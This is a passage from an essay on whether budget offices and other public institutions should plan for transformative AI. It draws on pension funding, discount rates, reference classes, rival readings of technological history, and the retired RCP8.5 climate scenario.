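| Promising a pension | Everyone is rich without one | Wages shrink as a share of income, or people live much longer | The legal promise, and the dispute over who pays |
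| Emitting carbon | Removing it becomes cheap | Growth raises emissions and damage | Extinct species and lost ice |

A wall that costs $100 million and prevents $5 million of damage a year pays for itself in 20 years, ignoring interest. If AI transformed construction after that, the wall would still have been a good investment. Extra height that the city won't need until 2070 is different, because AI might make it cheap to add by then. The city could lay strong foundations now and leave the extra height for later. A planner who assumed that AI would change nothing might build the full height at once.

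Fortune (2026) reported Elon Musk's claim that AI will create such abundance that saving for retirement will become irrelevant. The columnist Allison Schrager replied, in a piece reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2026), that AI might instead disappoint investors, in which case share prices would fall and the government would collect less tax while owing the same benefits.

But a public pension could also run short of money if AI succeeds. If most of the gain went to owners of capital, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, a tax on wages would bring in little extra money. If AI also lengthened the average retirement from 20 years to 30, the system would cost 50% more. The country could afford the pensions it had promised, but the money would not reach the pension fund unless the law changed. Decisions about pension funding therefore matter whether or not AI succeeds.

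Private savings may matter in both worlds too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI* (2023), advises people who worry about AI to keep saving, partly because starting with capital would be very important in some transformed worlds. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* says that the wealth people hold when growth takes off might determine their share of resources for thousands of years or longer, or that money might become worthless. Mowshowitz also recalls that RAND's nuclear strategists didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. The nuclear war they expected never came, so they presumably retired with less money.

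Carbon emissions are the hardest of the three to dismiss. AI might make it cheap to take carbon dioxide out of the air, but that would not bring back an extinct species or quickly rebuild an ice sheet. In Ye and colleagues' model, an industrial revolution set off by AI lowers the best carbon tax for 2025 by only roughly half. If that revolution came, a government that had assumed it wouldn't would have set the tax almost twice as high as it should be.

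Analysts could settle this dispute one decision at a time by checking whether the best option, or the right amount to spend, would change in a world transformed by AI. For next year's road repairs, neither would probably change, so the officials in charge could safely ignore AI.

### How the British Treasury allows for plans that come to nothing

The British government already makes a general allowance for futures that its analysts leave out. To compare costs and benefits in different years, officials reduce a future benefit by 3.5% for each year they have to wait for it, up to 30 years, and by less after that. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) explains that one percentage point of this rate is for "unpredictable risks that are not normally included in appraisal". Between 2026 and 2070, that point alone reduces the value of a benefit by

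1 − 1 / 1.01^44 ≈ 35%.

This is roughly what officials would do if they thought there was a 1% chance each year that the benefit would disappear.

The allowance covers several kinds of risk. Freeman, Groom and Spackman (2018), in *Social Discount Rates for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, list a catastrophe that essentially ends the current social structure, the tendency of benefits to rise and fall with national income, and risks that analysts overlook. For example, few planners of German nuclear power stations would have considered that a tsunami in Japan might lead to the stations' early closure. The Stern Review of climate economics counted only the collapse of society and used 0.1% a year, which reduces the value of a benefit in 2070 by 4%.

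Applying the same allowance to every project is crude. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, point out that the allowance combines the risks of extinction, individual death and project obsolescence without specifying how much each contributes. They recommend counting obsolescence in the estimate of each project's benefits. For a sea wall, analysts would then have to estimate the chance that cheaper construction makes it redundant.

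Freeman and Groom also want a lower discount rate for projects that help most when society is in trouble, such as preparations for a pandemic. Under their proposed rates, a benefit of £1 million in 2070 would be valued today at about £557,000 if it came from such a project and £292,000 if it came from an ordinary one. A fund that supported people after a collapse in wages might qualify for the lower rate. For projects that could change the growth of the whole economy, they recommend a full analysis of the effects on people's welfare instead of a standard rate.

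### Whether anyone can assess an event without precedent

Sceptics argue that a reliable assessment of transformative AI needs a record of similar events, like the record of deaths that lets actuaries trust their death rates. AI has never transformed an economy, so no such record exists, and sceptics conclude that an institution known for careful statistics should not attempt the assessment.

The usual reply is that every event is unique in some way, and forecasters deal with this by placing each event in a class of similar ones. But an event belongs to many classes, and forecasts can differ greatly depending on which class is chosen. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

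One class consists of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, two events in roughly 10,000 years. At that rate, the chance of another in the 74 years to 2100 is about 1.5%. Ye and colleagues, however, count three industrial revolutions since about 1760. At that rate, the chance of at least one more by 2100 is

1 − e^(−3 × 74 / 266) ≈ 57%.

A third forecaster might group AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers. Neither pushed growth in rich countries outside its usual range, so this forecaster would expect growth to stay in that range with AI too.

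The historical record doesn't show which class is right. The digital revolution helps raise the second estimate to 57%, but it changed the world less than the definition of transformative AI requires. The problem with the first class is that it would have given almost the same answer in 1950, before anyone had built a machine that could hold a conversation or prove a theorem.

### Rival readings of technological history

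Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the debate about transformative AI is largely a disagreement about history. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics". The two camps differ on three questions:

- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether anyone could recognise it;
- how much of the past, and how much of the future, a forecast should cover;
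- whether innovation will speed up, continue at a steady pace or stall.

These differences could help explain why well-informed people disagree so widely. Epoch AI notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years, while William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a century.

Both camps have made wrong forecasts by extrapolating from historical trends. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams predicted from the growth of coal mining that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. More recently, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued that progress as a whole is exponential because each technology levels off in an S-curve but the next one climbs more steeply. He expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

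Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks all human progress follows a single S-curve and that we are near its middle. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. Around 92% of people in the United States now use the internet. The first half of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth, so we can't tell from the data whether Modis or Kurzweil is right until we see whether growth slows.

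Fisher and Severini describe the third question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, stays steady if the two grow at the same rate, and accelerates if innovations grow faster. They cite research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, the amount of research has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. AI could make the supply of research grow much faster than that, but it might not ease other bottlenecks, such as clinical trials.

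Fisher and Severini think transformationalists have the heavier burden of proof because they must argue that non-biological intelligence is possible and identifiable, that long-run history follows a constant pattern, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. But transformationalists don't need to show all of this. Machines could transform the economy by doing people's work, even if philosophers didn't agree to call them intelligent. Davidson's argument for explosive growth likewise depends on machines replacing workers and researchers, which they could do even if technology had not followed a single curve throughout history.

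Official forecasters also rely on an interpretation of history. By projecting steady productivity growth to 2100, the Social Security trustees in effect assume that innovations and bottlenecks will stay roughly in balance for 74 years. That assumption is more familiar than explosive growth, but it also needs to be justified.

Fisher and Severini wrote before this year's results in mathematics. They cite Acemoglu's argument that AI trained on human behaviour won't do better than people at tasks without good information about the desired outcome. The new results don't refute this, because a computer can check a proof. Similar success in management or design, where answers are harder to check, would be much stronger evidence against the skeptics.

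### Reasoning from mechanism

Forecasters can also examine how an outcome would come about instead of looking for similar events. The history of RCP8.5, the climate scenario that SSP5-8.5 later replaced, shows how this can help. When researchers published it in 2011, global CO2 emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by almost half. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that continued rapid growth in coal use seemed realistic at the time.

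In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi noted that the scenario would require coal use to rise fivefold by 2100, and they questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal. Years before the scenario was officially retired, they showed that it was very unlikely, without finding a similar century to compare it with.

But reasoning from mechanism can also fail. Energy modellers understood quite well how solar panels worked and who bought them, yet for years they expected prices to fall much more slowly than they did. Extending the past trend would have given better forecasts.

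For AI, the method is probably better at finding weak steps in an argument than at producing a probability or a date. Forecasters can give evidence for each step towards explosive growth, and readers can check it. Readers could not check the 1983 argument of the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in this way. He was more certain that superhuman technology would arrive than of how it would, and according to Fisher and Severini, he wrote that the process "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". A budget office shouldn't accept an argument that leaves the process unexplained.

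A forecasting contest between the two methods could help settle this dispute long before 2070. Some forecasters would reason from past technologies and others from mechanism, and both groups would answer the same questions about the next five years. They might forecast when AI will complete month-long projects unaided, how many firms will use it for such projects, and whether drug trials will get shorter. If one group did consistently better, institutions would have a reason to prefer its method, although five years of success would be limited evidence that the method works for fifty-year forecasts.

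### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The remaining dispute is about the institution's reputation. An official projection is useful only if people trust it, so one argument holds that a budget office should protect its reputation by staying silent about transformative AI. If the office describes an economy transformed by AI and nothing of the kind has happened 20 years later, its critics will quote the passage whenever they dislike its figures. In the meantime, AI companies may have used the passage to lobby for subsidies, and governments may have started racing to develop the technology first.

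RCP8.5 is a well-documented case of an extreme climate scenario that damaged the standing of people who used it and of some who didn't create it. Researchers chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. Detlef van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that it was always a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

Some scientists called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if the world would follow it unless governments acted. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who made the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Rutgers Climate and Energy Institute's *Why Scientists Retired the Dire Climate Scenario Used for Over a Decade* notes that the confusion fuelled claims that climate risks were exaggerated.

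Several sources made those claims. In *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, the clean-energy analyst Michael Liebreich says he has campaigned against the scenario since 2018 and complains that leaders accepted it "on trust". In *RCP8.5*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute blames the scenario for costly climate regulations, though this think tank campaigns against such regulations anyway. In May 2025, a White House executive order cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science.

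Then, in April 2026, van Vuuren and colleagues called such high emissions implausible. On 16 May, President Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He presumably meant the IPCC, but McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC neither developed nor owned the scenario and had made no such admission. Its comments on the new scenarios carried no more weight than any other reviewer's. An institution can be blamed for an extreme scenario that it used but did not develop.

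This case supports the argument for silence only in part. Many of the attackers already opposed climate policy, and their attacks don't show that the public trusts the IPCC less. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, calls the attacks bad faith in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), because researchers update their scenarios in every round. But critics fairly objected that people had too often read RCP8.5 as business as usual. Hausfather called this "a reasonable criticism" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the executive order quoted scientists' own warnings against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome. Scientists could have studied the same high emissions and avoided much of the trouble by labelling the scenario correctly.

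Removing a scenario can cause confusion too. *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026) reports that researchers retired the best case at the same time, because the world had missed its chance to meet its most ambitious climate target. Trump's post mentioned only the worst case. The change also did not rule out extreme warming. Hausfather and colleagues expect the new High scenario to reach about the same warming as RCP8.5, but around 2150 instead of 2100.

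### Blame for leaving something out

Silence about a risk can also damage an institution's reputation. Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's main plan, from 2011, was for influenza, although SARS, another coronavirus disease, had spread to several countries in 2003. The IPCC also drew complaints for leaving faster ice flow out of its 2007 sea-level totals.

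These cases suggest that officials who include an extreme possibility can face ridicule every year that it fails to happen, while those who omit it usually face blame only after it happens. The cases are too few to show which choice is riskier in general. If the event has a 30% chance of happening by 2075, there is a 70% chance that those who warned of it will seem to have worried about nothing. Officials who care mainly about their reputation may therefore prefer silence even when a warning would serve the public better. They may also suspect that, after transformative AI arrives, nobody will check whether old budget reports mentioned it.

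### Lobbying and forecasts that change the outcome

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI already skews many debates about AI's effects on society. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, worries that people start by speculating about AGI and end by treating it as a fixed constraint on policy, instead of something governments could promote or avoid. An official projection could make both problems worse.

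But the lobbying would continue without an official assessment. AI companies already publish their own predictions, and a minister may have little else to rely on. A budget office could also answer AlgorithmWatch's objection by stating which policies would make the transformation more or less likely.

Fisher and Severini describe a more serious danger. States and companies that believe AGI is inevitable have a strong incentive to build it first, and if enough of them do so, their belief may make it inevitable. A forecast can therefore help to cause the event it describes. Suppose that publishing a probability of q changes the true probability to

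p = 0.20 + 0.3q.

If forecasters published 20%, doing so would raise the true figure to 26% and make their forecast wrong. They would have to publish about 29% to be right, since 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.29 ≈ 0.29.

A warning could also make transformative AI less likely. Suppose voters respond to a published forecast q by demanding restrictions on AI, so that the actual probability is p = 0.50 − 0.4q. Publishing 50% would then reduce the probability to 30%. The forecast that stays correct after publication is about 36%, but forecasters can find it only if they know how people will react.

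The size of the reaction to a published forecast matters most. If the 0.3 in the first example were 0.01, publishing 20% would raise the true probability only to 20.2%. A pension report probably has a similarly small effect, since companies are already investing huge sums in AI without one. A president who announced that AGI was inevitable and that the country must build it first could have a much larger effect.

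RCP8.5 shows how hard it is to measure such an effect afterwards. Chris Smith, one of the researchers behind the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was plausible in 2010 but became implausible because the world slowed the growth of emissions. Hausfather and colleagues think emissions as high as RCP8.5's may never have been particularly plausible. Even if Smith is right, falling energy prices may have done more to slow that growth than frightening projections did.

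The effect on trust would be easier to study. A budget office could show randomly chosen readers its outlook with or without a passage on AI, then ask how much they trust the office and whether they read the passage as a prediction. It could repeat the questions after asking them to imagine that 20 years had passed without a transformation. Researchers could measure the effect on lobbying by counting how often companies cite the passage in submissions to government and checking whether they quote its caveats.
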